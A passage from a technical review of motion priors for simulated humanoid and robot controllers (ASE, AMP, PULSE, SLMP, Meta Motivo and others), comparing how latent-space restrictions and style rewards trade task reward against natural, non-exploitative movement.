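The first part makes the movement look human. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distribution of the character's transitions (d^π) differs from that of the recorded ones (d^M). It is too hard to compute directly, so Peng and colleagues train a discriminator D that estimates the probability that a transition came from the recordings. The character earns −log(1 − D) for each transition, which is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. The discriminator keeps training on the character's latest movements, so a movement that wrongly earns a high score soon stops doing so.

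A decoder could do well on this part by learning one movement and ignoring the code. The second part prevents that. I(s, s′; z | π) is the mutual information between the code and the movement, or how much an observer could learn about the code by watching the character. To estimate it, a second network, the encoder, predicts the code from a single transition. Apart from a constant, the character's bonus is β = 0.5 times the cosine of the angle between the predicted code and the true code, both of which are unit vectors. This bonus is high only if different codes produce visibly different movements. A smaller term penalises the decoder when very different codes lead to similar actions.

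During pre-training, the system draws codes at random and holds each for 1 to 150 steps, so the decoder also learns to move between skills. In one episode out of ten, the character starts fallen in a random position. Pre-training used over 10 billion samples, or about ten years of simulated time, and took about ten days on one graphics processor.

To check how much of the data the decoder had learned, Peng and colleagues gave it random codes and matched each resulting movement to the most similar clip. Without the mutual-information and diversity terms, a large share of the movements matched one clip of the character standing idle. With them, the matches spread much more evenly over the clips, though Peng and colleagues concede that the decoder still misses some of the variety in the data. Tan and colleagues later trained the decoder on two hours of combat and found its random movements repetitive.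 These gaps matter for task performance because the high-level policy can't use a skill that the decoder failed to learn, even if the skill is in the data.

### Learning a task through the decoder

For each task, a new high-level policy chooses a code six times a second, and the decoder acts on it 30 times a second. The restriction comes entirely from the decoder's training, which taught it to turn every code into movement like the recordings. Latent spaces often also restrict a policy by giving it fewer numbers to choose, but ASE's codes have 64 numbers, while a raw action has only 31.

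The sphere keeps the high-level policy close to codes seen in training and also helps it explore. The policy picks a point in the 64-dimensional space that contains the sphere, and the system rescales it to length 1. At the start of training, the points cluster around the sphere's centre, so they lie in every direction from it and the character tries all its skills. The policy can later shift its points away from the centre towards the skills that earn the most reward. Random codes make the character travel in many directions, whereas random raw actions usually make it fall over within a few steps.

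### Task performance with and without the decoder

The five tasks have simple rewards. Reach rewards the character for holding the tip of its sword at a point within a metre of its pelvis. Speed rewards it for travelling in a given direction at a given speed of up to 7 metres per second, and Steering rewards it for travelling in one direction while facing another. Location uses the distance formula exp(−0.5d²). Strike rewards it for knocking over an object, and ends the episode if the character touches the object with anything but its sword.

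The table gives the average return on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). Each figure is an average over three trained models, and the ± values show the spread between them. The last column is for a decoder trained without the mutual-information term.

| Task | Trained from scratch | ASE | ASE without mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.56 ± 0.11 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
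| Speed | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.01 |
| Steering | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Location | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |
| Strike | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |

Training from scratch earned more on four of the five tasks, but three of those gaps are small. On Speed, for example, a character would earn returns of 0.95 and 0.93 if it were always 0.45 and 0.54 metres per second off the target speed, respectively. The decoder's quality has a larger effect. On every task except Location, removing the mutual-information term lowered the return by more than the gap between ASE and training from scratch. On Location, the two differences were about equal.

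The restriction also reduces the return most in Location, by about a third. Peng and colleagues attribute the higher returns of characters trained from scratch to unnatural movements such as the flinging, which appeared in Strike as well as Location. A character earns more by arriving sooner. If it earned nothing on the way and full reward once it arrived, the returns of 0.67 from scratch and 0.45 with ASE would mean that it spent 33% and 55% of its time travelling. The ASE character can run at close to 7 metres per second in the Speed task, so running speed is probably not the main reason it arrives later. The experiment does not show how much of the lost return came from tricks that the restriction blocked and how much from useful movements that the decoder never learned.

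On Reach, by contrast, the restricted policy earned a higher return than the policies trained from scratch, and the paper does not explain why. Flinging gains little when the target is within arm's length, and the task calls for a steady stance and precise control of the sword. An unrestricted policy could in principle make any movement that the decoder can, so its lower return must come from failing to find a good solution. The three models trained from scratch also differed far more on Reach than on any other task, as one would expect if some runs got stuck. This explanation fits the paper's remarks that policies trained from scratch have to relearn balance for every task and that random raw actions mostly end in a fall. The ASE character held the sword tip within 9 centimetres of the target on average. But it also had 10 billion samples of pre-training, and its advantage is lost with a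 poor decoder, since the version without mutual information did worse than training from scratch.

These results compare ASE only with training that has no anchor. Peng and colleagues did not train a policy with a KL penalty, for example by letting the decoder's weights change and penalising divergence from the original. They also judged naturalness from their own video, without a score or independent raters. Human ratings came later, in work on Meta Motivo, a humanoid controller. The returns are solid evidence of how much the restriction reduces proxy reward, but the evidence that the lost reward came from exploitation is mostly visual.

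### Unnatural movement that the decoder allows

Abrupt changes of code make the character jitter. Pre-training does little to prevent this because the discriminator scores one transition at a time. It can reward each moment of a sword swing and a sidestep without evaluating whether a person would switch between them three times in half a second.

The low rate of six codes a second is one remedy, and is itself a small hard restriction because it limits how often the character can change skill. The other is a soft style reward, which Peng and colleagues add while training the high-level policy:

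$$r=0.9\,r_{\text{task}}-0.1\,\log(1-D(s,s'))$$

D is the discriminator from pre-training, now frozen, so this stage needs no motion data. The listed settings for task training include this reward, so the returns in the table appear to reflect both the decoder and the style reward. The paper gives no returns for the decoder alone, so it is unclear how much the smoothing reduces task reward.

The clips contain no examples of getting up, but the decoder also learned to do this because it had to recover from fallen positions in pre-training. In 500 trials, Peng and colleagues pushed the character with a force of 500 to 1,000 newtons for half a second, and it recovered from every fall, in 0.31 seconds on average and 4.1 seconds at most. (They counted any contact between the ground and a body part other than the feet as a fall, so many of the falls were probably brief.) Some recoveries looked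 plausible, such as using the hands to break a fall. Others relied on overly energetic spins and flips, the kind of movement that the decoder was meant to exclude. Because the decoder is frozen, these movements remain available in every task. The paper suggests adding recordings of people getting up.

### Adversarial Motion Priors: a style reward without a decoder

The style reward comes from Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an earlier system in which the policy controls the joints directly and nothing limits the movements it can make. In AMP, Peng and colleagues give the task reward and the style reward equal weight, 0.5 each. They train the discriminator to output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the character's, and the style reward is

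$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

This gives 1 for a transition the discriminator scores as fully real, 0.75 for one it cannot classify either way, and 0 for one it scores as fully fake. After each batch of experience, the discriminator trains again on the character's recent movements and a store of older ones, so the policy cannot rely on the same discriminator mistake for long.

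Training a discriminator in this way approximately minimises a χ² divergence between the character's transitions and the recorded ones. AMP therefore compares the states the character passes through, as the occupancy penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues do, and even a small change in actions lowers the reward if it leads to an odd posture. But the discriminator receives only features of the body, such as joint angles and speeds, and not the goal, so it cannot penalise a natural walk to the wrong place.

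Although AMP excludes no movement, its data can limit the character severely. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to travel at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With clips of walking, jogging and running, it changed gait to suit the speed and achieved a return of 0.90. With walking clips alone it never broke into a run, and its return was 0.46. With running clips alone it could not match the slower speeds, and its return was 0.63. Here the soft anchor worked much like a limit on support. In other tasks it allowed behaviour that no clip showed. For example, a character falling forwards learned to tuck into a roll so that it could get up faster.

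Even a discriminator that keeps training can reward the wrong behaviour. Peng and colleagues saw this in characters trained to imitate motions with no task reward. When they removed joint speeds from the discriminator's inputs, a character meant to learn a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. With the full inputs, a character meant to learn a front flip shuffled forwards instead, to avoid falling.

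AMP's best evidence on exploitation comes from a robot, where quality can be measured by energy use instead of judged from video. Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands, using 4.5 seconds of dog motion capture and a style reward with a weight of 0.65. Without the style reward, the robot moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. It averaged 0.42 metres per second when told to move at 0.4, and 1.61 when told to move at 1.6, closer to the commands than the AMP robot's 0.36 and 1.52. But the AMP robot's cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed, was 1.07 at the lower speed and 1.12 at the higher, against 14.03 and 5.18 without the style reward.

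The researchers judged the vibrating policy too violent to try on the real robot, where the AMP policy worked. Measured by the proxy reward alone, the anchor reduced accuracy by between 4% and 10% of the commanded speed, but it turned a useless policy into a usable one for the true objective, a robot that can walk. A hand-written style reward with 13 terms also produced a usable gait, with a cost of transport between 1.37 and 1.54, so this exploit can be prevented without human or animal data.

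### Freezing the discriminator

AMP continually retrains its discriminator, so every new task needs the motion data again. Reusing a finished discriminator would avoid this but would remove the main protection against exploitation. A discriminator learns to separate recordings from the movements that one policy made during training. Its scores for other movements are largely arbitrary, and some will be far too high. A new policy trained to maximise those scores will find the overrated movements, and a frozen discriminator cannot learn to score them lower. The style reward then becomes a second proxy reward to exploit. ASE's version is especially vulnerable because −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. At D = 0.9999, the weighted style term is 0.92, slightly more than a perfect task score of 0.9.

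In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They trained a policy and a discriminator together with AMP, then froze the discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. The task was to reach a location while moving in one of twelve styles, such as a zombie walk or arms spread like an aeroplane. A separate classifier, not used in training, recognised the intended style 96% of the time with ordinary AMP and 21% of the time with the frozen discriminator. In the aeroplane style, both policies earned the same task reward (0.87), but the classifier never recognised the style in the policy trained with the frozen discriminator. The discriminator's accuracy also fell as training went on, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors.

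In a second set of tasks, the frozen discriminator ruined task performance as well. Dodgeball requires the character to avoid a ball thrown at 20 to 25 metres per second. The first three tasks used recordings of running, and the last task used three short clips of walking, jogging and running. All figures are average returns on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | No style reward | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
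|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodgeball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

Training with no style reward did worse than AMP on Location here, whereas the unanchored swordfighter beat ASE on its version of the task. The runs with no style reward varied widely (± 0.268), so some may never have found the fast, erratic solution. How much an anchor reduces performance evidently depends on how well the unanchored policy learns, as well as on what the anchor forbids.

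ASE also uses a frozen discriminator, and Peng and colleagues report that the decoder largely eliminates this kind of exploitation. The discriminator was trained against movements from the same decoder, so a policy that can act only through the decoder mostly produces movements the discriminator learned to score. It cannot easily produce strange movements, whose scores are arbitrary.

The contrast with AMP's frozen discriminator supports this account, but other differences could also explain it. ASE gives the style reward a weight of 0.1 instead of AMP's 0.5, so a policy gains less by exploiting it. ASE's discriminator also trained against a wide range of skills and falls, whereas AMP's trained against a policy for one task. The paper does not include a direct test, which would train a policy that outputs raw actions against ASE's frozen discriminator at the same weight.

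A frozen style reward can also remain effective without a decoder. Mu and colleagues propose SMP, which replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the random noise added to recorded movements. During task training, the system adds noise to the character's movement and rewards the policy according to how accurately the frozen model predicts that noise. Because the model trained on heavily distorted recordings, its predictions remain informative for movements unlike the originals. SMP matched AMP's 96% style accuracy and earned the highest return on all four tasks in the table. In Dodgeball, the character learned to jump out of the way, although its data contained only running. SMP could not reliably reproduce one of the twelve styles, skipping, where its accuracy was 65% against AMP's 99%. It was also slower to train, taking 11.5 hours on a task that took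 AMP 6.2.

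## PULSE and later latent spaces built from large motion-capture sets

The ASE swordfighter learned from half an hour of clips, and its decoder still did not cover all of them. A humanoid that has to climb stairs, pick things up or copy a person wearing a headset needs a far wider range of movement. *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PULSE, a latent space built from about 40 hours of recordings in AMASS, a large archive of human motion capture. Several groups have since used PULSE or tried to fix it, and their experiments show how much performance a policy loses under a broader hard restriction and how easily it can get around that restriction.

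### Distilling an imitator into codes

ASE's decoder only had to produce movement that a discriminator would classify as recorded, so it didn't have to learn any particular clip. Luo and colleagues started with an imitator, a controller that receives the next frame of a recording and moves the humanoid to match it. It followed all 11,313 training sequences and 99.2% of 138 held-out ones. Because a new task doesn't come with a recording to follow, they then compressed the imitator's skills into a decoder that needs only the body's state and a code of 32 numbers, compared with the 69 needed to control the humanoid's joints directly.

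Three networks learn together. The encoder sees the body's state and the next frame, and outputs a distribution over codes. The decoder turns the state and a sampled code into an action. The prior sees only the body's state and predicts which codes the encoder will choose. During training the new controller moves the humanoid, and in every state it reaches, the imitator supplies the action that it would have taken. The loss is

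$$\mathcal{L}=\|a_{\text{imitator}}-a\|^2+\alpha\,\|\mu^e_t-\mu^e_{t-1}\|^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{encoder}\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The first term rewards copying the imitator. The second keeps the encoder's average codes for successive moments (μᵉ) close together, so that the latent space is smooth. The third, the variational bottleneck, limits the information in each code by penalising anything the prior could not predict from the body's state. Compression loses some skill. The compressed controller followed 97.1% of the held-out sequences, and its mean joint error was 54.1 millimetres, compared with 36.1 for the imitator.

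For a new task, Luo and colleagues freeze the decoder D and the prior, and train a high-level policy to output a correction u to the prior's average code μᵖ:

$$a=D\big(s,\;\mu^{p}(s)+u(s,g)\big)$$

Here, s is the body's state and g is the goal. If u is zero, the humanoid continues with a typical movement for its current pose. A policy that starts with u near zero therefore begins with plausible human motion and learns to depart from it.

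### Precision lost and exploration gained

The paper's hardest test is virtual-reality tracking. The policy receives the position and orientation of a user's headset and two hand controllers, and must make the humanoid reproduce the user's movement. Luo and colleagues compared PULSE with a policy trained from scratch and with an ASE decoder trained on the same AMASS data. They measured joint errors across the whole body for held-out AMASS sequences, but only at the three tracked devices for 14 recordings of real headset users, which have no full-body data.

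| Controller | Held-out sequences tracked | Mean joint error | Real recordings tracked | Mean device error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 93.4% | 88.6 mm | 14 of 14 | 68.4 mm |
| Trained from scratch | 93.4% | 80.4 mm | 14 of 14 | 43.3 mm |
| ASE, 30 codes a second | 37.6% | 120.5 mm | 7 of 14 | 99.0 mm |

PULSE succeeded as often as training from scratch but tracked less precisely, with about 10% more error on the held-out sequences and 58% more on the real recordings. This is a real loss in task performance, because the target is recorded human movement and a policy can't get closer to it by moving strangely. On the swordfighter's Location task, by contrast, part of the reward lost to the restriction came from flinging that nobody wanted. The policy trained from scratch also had lower acceleration error on both sets, so its precision did not come from jitter. The loss is mostly in the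 body's overall position, since the joint errors measured relative to the body's root were almost identical (67.7 and 67.4 mm). Luo and colleagues suggest that PULSE sometimes gives up precision to stay stable.

The result was the opposite on four other tasks, in which the humanoid had to run at a set speed, reach a point with its right hand, strike a target, or follow a path over stairs, slopes and obstacles. Over three training runs per task, policies using PULSE learned faster than policies trained from scratch and ended with at least as high a return. The PULSE policies used no style reward, and Luo and colleagues judged their movement human-like, though again only from video.

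The restriction made a good solution easier to find, as it probably did in the swordfighter's Reach task. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by adding random variation to its actions and reinforcing whatever works, so it can't learn from a movement that never happens. Suppose that stepping onto a stair needs 20 joints to move the right way at once. If random noise moves each joint the right way half the time, all 20 do so about once in a million tries. A decoder trained on people climbing stairs moves those joints together, so the policy only has to find a suitable code by chance. Headset tracking depends less on such luck, because the policy receives target positions for the head and hands at every step. In that task, the policy trained from scratch eventually overtook PULSE, although PULSE learned faster.

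An ablation in the same paper separates the effect of where the search begins from the effect of the restriction. Success on held-out headset tracking fell from 93.4% to 18.1% when the high-level policy had to output the whole code instead of a correction to the prior's. Both versions used the same frozen decoder, and μᵖ depends only on the body's state, so the same codes were available to both policies. The 75-point gap therefore came entirely from where the search began. Success also fell to 60.8% without the term that keeps successive codes close, and to 45.6% with a fixed prior that ignores the body's state.

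ASE followed 79.8% of the training sequences but only 37.6% of the held-out ones, which fits the view that adversarial training covers large, varied datasets poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ASE, though, because Luo and colleagues pre-trained it on about 1 billion samples, less than a tenth of what the original ASE work used for a far smaller dataset.

### Whether unbounded codes restrict the policy

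PULSE sets no limit on the correction u. The KL term in its loss shapes the codes during pre-training, but nothing penalises the high-level policy for large corrections later, so it can choose codes for which the decoder is unreliable. A code of 32 numbers can't set 69 joint targets independently, so the policy can't produce most combinations of targets in any given state, but the combinations it can produce aren't guaranteed to look human.

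Bae, Won and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation*. They trained PULSE on 3.5 hours of motion capture and first drew codes at random from its prior. The resulting movement was closer to the recordings than that of any other latent space they tried, and they discarded less than 1% of it as too far from any recorded movement. They then trained a high-level policy. In one task the humanoid had to reach a point on the ground, and most of the reward came from the distance formula that led the unanchored swordfighter to fling itself at its target. With PULSE, the humanoid also moved less naturally in order to arrive sooner, which earned more reward. This is the same proxy exploitation through a decoder trained on human motion, though Bae and colleagues show it only in images and video and do not measure it.

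The results for a second task are quantitative but harder to interpret. The policy saw only the path of a person's head, and its reward depended only on the head, so whole-body error gives a separate check on quality. PULSE's mean joint error was 168.7 mm, against 96.9 mm for the paper's own method. However, PULSE also followed the head less accurately, which would not happen if the policy were merely exploiting the reward. PULSE also did badly at filling in the movement between given poses (181.8 mm against 121.1 mm), where the reward compared the whole body with the recording and odd movement earned nothing. Bae and colleagues found PULSE very sensitive to the amount of exploration noise, so some of the gap is probably due to poor training.

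Their remedy keeps the prior's continuous code but makes the high-level policy choose its correction from a learned list of 1,024. In any state, the policy can't choose a correction outside this list, however large the reward. Choosing from a list usually makes movement jerky because successive choices can be far apart, and a version that used only listed codes did jitter. Adding the chosen correction to the prior's smoothly changing code removed most of the jitter, and on the point-reaching task only this hybrid stood naturally after arriving.

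The hybrid's restriction can also be tightened or loosened. Bae and colleagues trained eight lists of codes, each refining the choice made from the lists before it, and a task can use as many as it needs. Using more lists covers more of the recorded data but also allows more movement unlike it. Random codes from one list reproduced 25.3% of the recorded transitions and codes from all eight reproduced 31.0%, while the average distance from the recordings rose from 0.82 to 1.02 on the paper's normalised scale. PULSE reproduced 26.7% at a distance of 0.80.

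Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, met the same weakness on a robot. Five amateur players recorded five hours of separate strokes and steps, and the researchers distilled these into a PULSE-style latent space for a Unitree G1 humanoid. They warn that a high-level policy without further limits easily exploits such a space. It may switch back and forth between ways of running on its way to the ball, for example, and still return the shot. They therefore limit the correction:

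$$z=\mu^{p}(s)+\lambda\,\sigma^{p}(s)\tanh(u)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each number in the code stays within λ standard deviations (σᵖ) of the prior's mean. The limit tightens automatically in states where the recorded movements vary little, such as the middle of a swing. PLAS has a similar limit but bases it on one distribution for all states.

The recordings of the racket wrist were too imprecise to hit a ball with, so Zhang and colleagues let the policy command that wrist directly, outside the decoder, and penalised large corrections. The wrist is therefore under a soft restriction, while the rest of the robot's body is under a hard one. The robot has kept up rallies with human players. The reward also penalises jerky movement and strokes in the wrong style, so the limit on codes was not the only thing keeping the motion natural.

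### Putting the codes on a sphere

ASE avoids extreme codes by putting all codes on a sphere. Tan and colleagues tested whether a spherical latent space is enough when the decoder is trained by imitation, as in PULSE. They distilled an imitator trained on two hours of kickboxing into four kinds of latent space, then gave each decoder random codes and counted how often the humanoid was still standing after ten seconds.

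| Latent space | Recorded clips tracked | No fall in 10 seconds of random codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian codes, as in PULSE | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| Codes from a learned list | 99.0% | 12.4% |
| Sphere alone | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| SLMP (sphere with extra training) | 100.0% | 99.8% |

All four decoders could reproduce the recordings almost perfectly, so tracking accuracy says very little about how they behave elsewhere in the latent space. Using the sphere alone gave the worst results. The sphere limits the magnitude of a code, but in 64 dimensions the encoder uses only a small part of the surface, and the decoder was never trained on the rest.

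Tan and colleagues' method, SLMP, trains the rest of the latent space by also drawing a random code in each state and pulling the resulting action towards the imitator's. The pull is stronger if the random code is near the encoder's, and if a discriminator scores the action as unlike the imitator's. At the paper's settings, the distance weighting falls only from 1 to 0.82 across the whole sphere, so almost every code gets some training.

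The low figure for Gaussian codes seems to contradict the good random motion that Bae and colleagues got from PULSE, but the difference most likely comes from how the codes were sampled. Bae and colleagues sampled from the learned prior, close to codes the encoder would produce, whereas Tan and colleagues attributed the falls to the outer regions of the latent space, where the decoder had little training. Kickboxing also leaves less room for error than ordinary movement. Both results suggest that a PULSE-style decoder is reliable near its prior and poor further out, where an unbounded correction can take it. SLMP's 99.8% was measured on random codes, but training pushes a policy towards the codes with the highest reward, so the remaining 0.2% may be enough for it to exploit.

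Better codes also did not correct a badly chosen reward. Tan and colleagues used SLMP to train two humanoids to fight each other. When the policy was rewarded for facing the opponent, standing close, moving and making contact, the fighters often ended up standing next to each other without throwing a proper strike. Standing near someone is natural human behaviour, so a latent space of human movement would not exclude it. Adding an AMP-style reward for realism led to repetitive punching, while rewarding only hits and knockdowns produced varied attacks and evasions. The researchers judged all these results by eye.

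### Coverage as the main cost

With these latent spaces, skills missing from the decoder usually reduce performance more than the lost precision does. The effect of missing skills is also hard to measure, since a policy can fail either because no code produces the needed movement or because the policy has not found that code.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBody*, provide a case that distinguishes these. They distilled about 140 hours of motion into 16-number codes on a unit sphere, which they say stops the codes' length from drifting. A separate network then turned the desired positions of a few body parts into a code. It failed on poses that were rare in the data, such as very low reaches, and on tracing large letters in the air. Li and colleagues then kept the decoder frozen and used reinforcement learning to train a small correction to the codes. Success rose from 0% to 97.9% at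 writing in the air, from 3.0% to 95.6% at reaching into a container, and from 10.5% to 96.0% at reaching past a barrier.

The decoder had not changed, so it must already have been able to produce these movements, and the earlier failures came only from the choice of code. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that a latent space lacks a skill. AnyBody does have gaps. Li and colleagues deliberately removed crawling and extreme jumping from the data because they wanted a robot that handles objects, and the controller still struggles with very uncommon movements. They compared the policy before and after training in the latent space, but not with a policy trained from scratch, and they did not measure whether the corrected movement stayed as human-like as before.

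The original PULSE humanoid also has no movable fingers, which the later PULSE-X adds. In *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning*, a humanoid sees through cameras in its head and uses PULSE-X to pick up household objects. It grasped five unfamiliar objects in 90.1% of trials, against 71.4% for a policy that controlled the joints directly. The paper credits PULSE-X with the improvement, but the PULSE-X policy learned by reinforcement learning, while the joint-control policy learned by copying a teacher policy. A PULSE-X policy that also learned by copying succeeded in only 68.2% of trials.

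In that fairer comparison, PULSE-X didn't raise the success rate, but it reduced the error in placing objects with the right hand from 41.6 mm to 16.3 mm. The researchers judged its behaviour more human-like by eye, without measuring it, and noted that the humanoid still shakes its head occasionally. The experiment is decent evidence that a latent space can support a difficult visual task, but it gives little indication of how much the latent space helps.

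A latent space that covers finger movement may still contain no information about objects. Berndt, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *PiHand* that priors built from human movement alone leave the policy to discover contact in a space that was not organised for it. They trained policies to imitate recordings of hands holding objects, then distilled them into codes that depend on the object's shape and motion as well as the hand's. The high-level policy can correct these codes only within fixed bounds. The baselines included policies that explored raw actions and policies with hand-only priors. On unfamiliar objects from two datasets, the success rate of *PiHand* was 14.0 and 16.9 percentage points above the baselines. Its success rate was twice that of the best baseline for catching, which was absent from the prior's training data, and 4.3 times for passing an object from one hand to the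 other. The content of the motion data evidently matters as much as the number of hours recorded.

The best measurements of natural movement come from *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion*, which applies the PULSE method to an hour of recordings of a rat in an open arena, then trains policies to run at set speeds. The researchers compared 18 features of each gait, such as the timing between limbs, with those of real rats. The policy with the latent space and the policy trained from scratch both matched the target speeds, but the latent space kept the movement much closer to a real rat's. With it, the trot differed from a real one by 1.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 11.0 without it. The figures were 0.6 and 3.4 for walking, and 1.9 and 5.9 for galloping.

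The recordings contained no trotting or galloping. The decoder had learned how a rat's limbs work together, and the high-level policy used this coordination to produce gaits that were not in the recordings. A latent space can therefore produce movements outside its training data, which is useful when the new movement is a gallop but could equally allow unwanted movements.

Left to itself, however, the rat did very little. When the researchers drew random codes from the PULSE-style prior, it settled into one kind of behaviour, such as walking or sitting, and stayed there. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours, over 842 rollouts of five seconds at each noise level. The prior fell short of the recordings at all but very high noise, where the movement became less realistic. The paper traces this to the loss that trains the prior,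 which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]=I(z;g\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p)\big]$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes, given the state s and the coming movement g, p is the prior, and m is the average of q over everything the rat might do next from that state. The first part is the information that a code carries about the coming movement, and reducing it makes imitation worse. The second part pulls the prior towards m, which covers the full range of possible next movements. Because one weight controls both parts, it has to stay small enough for good imitation, and the prior ends up mostly predicting that the current movement will continue.

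The researchers therefore trained a second prior after freezing the encoder, which makes the first part constant and therefore harmless. The second prior's KL divergence from the encoder was 5.9 nats instead of 14.4. Random codes from it matched the variety of the recordings at low noise and gave more realistic movement at every noise level. It was less stable to steer, so the full system, SCAMPER, keeps both priors. The high-level policy learns when to correct the original prior's code and when to use random codes from the second.

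The difference showed in a foraging task where the rat had to find treats in a circular arena. All the methods found some treats when these could appear near the starting point, but only SCAMPER solved the task when every treat was far away. Training from scratch failed, as did a version of SCAMPER with only the original prior, even though its decoder could produce the movements needed to reach every treat.

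## Meta Motivo: task reward against human-likeness as judged by people

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated humanoid, with policies trained from scratch on one task each. Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as those policies. Fifty people then judged which movement looked more human-like. They chose Meta Motivo in 83% of comparisons and the single-task policies in 4%. For ASE, PULSE and most of their successors, the researchers had judged how natural the movement looked by watching their own videos.

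### Turning a reward into a code

ASE and PULSE need a new high-level policy for every task, but Meta Motivo needs no further training. It calculates one code of 256 numbers from the reward and keeps that code for the whole episode. Its training method, FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation), makes this possible by learning in advance where each code will take the humanoid.

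A policy's expected future reward depends on which states it will visit and how much reward each of those states earns. Only the second part changes with the task. FB-CPR learns the first part with two networks. The forward network F takes the current state s, an action a and a code z, and the backward network B takes a possible future state s′. Each outputs 256 numbers. Multiplying the two lists together and adding up the results estimates how often the policy with code z will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training experience, with later visits counting for less. The expected future reward is then

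$$Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big]$$

The second formula turns a reward r into a code z_r by averaging B over many sample states, weighting each state by its reward. During pre-training, the policy for each code z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z)ᵀz, so the policy for a new reward is the one with code z_r. Goals and movements also have codes in the same space. The code for a target pose is B of that pose, and the code for a recorded clip is the average of B over its frames.

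Suppose B had only two outputs, one large when the humanoid moves fast and the other large when its left hand is high. A reward for running with the left hand raised would give a code in which both numbers are large. The real code has 256 numbers, which have no such labels. Tirinzoni and colleagues calculate it from 100,000 states in the training experience, giving extra weight to those with high rewards, which takes about ten seconds.

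A list of 256 numbers cannot capture every detail of a reward, and two rewards encoded as the same list produce the same policy. This loss of detail makes it harder for the policy to exploit a small flaw in the reward, but also to meet a precise requirement.

### A soft pull in training and a hard restriction in use

The human data enters during pre-training, as 8,902 clips from AMASS with a total length of about 29 hours. For each code, the policy maximises

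$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\pi(s,z)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M}(s,z)\big)$$

Here p_π is the distribution of states and codes that the policies produce, p_M is the same distribution for the recorded clips, and α is the penalty weight. This is a KL penalty on the states the humanoid passes through, like the occupancy penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. A discriminator D estimates the KL divergence by learning to distinguish recorded pairs of states and codes from simulated ones, and the policy receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D) for each state.

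Because the discriminator also receives the code, a policy given the code of a dance clip has to pass through states from that dance. ASE's discriminator does not receive the code, so it accepts any human-looking movement for any code. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the code from their discriminator's inputs, the humanoid followed recorded clips less accurately but earned about as much task reward.

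This anchor is soft, so the policies can move away from the clips. Random codes produced movements further from any recording than those of an ASE controller trained on the same data. After pre-training, however, the restriction is hard, because the networks stay fixed and a new reward can change only the code. It is tighter than ASE's in one respect, because ASE's high-level policy can choose a new code six times a second.

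Meta Motivo also searches less for high rewards than a high-level policy does. A high-level policy tries many codes and reinforces those that score well, whereas Meta Motivo calculates its code with a formula and never tests it against the reward. A task reward also cannot push Meta Motivo to exploit a frozen discriminator, because it uses the discriminator only in pre-training. But these two limits cannot remove unnatural movements that the soft penalty did not prevent. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing.

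### Reward lost on 45 tasks

TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the unanchored policies separately on each of 45 rewards. Each reward gives at most 1 point per step over 300 steps, or ten seconds. The table gives average returns, using the best of five training runs for TD3. The last column gives the ratio of the two returns, averaged over the tasks in each group.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | TD3 | Meta Motivo | Share of TD3's return |
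|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 251 | 219 | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and other ground poses | 6 | 275 | 194 | 71% |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 271 | 179 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 153 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 48% |
| Rotating | 6 | 252 | 108 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| All tasks | 45 | 250 | 152 | 61% |

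Meta Motivo does best on movements that are common in motion-capture data and worst on movements unlike that data. For example, it earned 90% of TD3's return for holding a face-down crawling position but 8% for crawling forwards in that position. Tirinzoni and colleagues name movement on the ground as a particular weakness.

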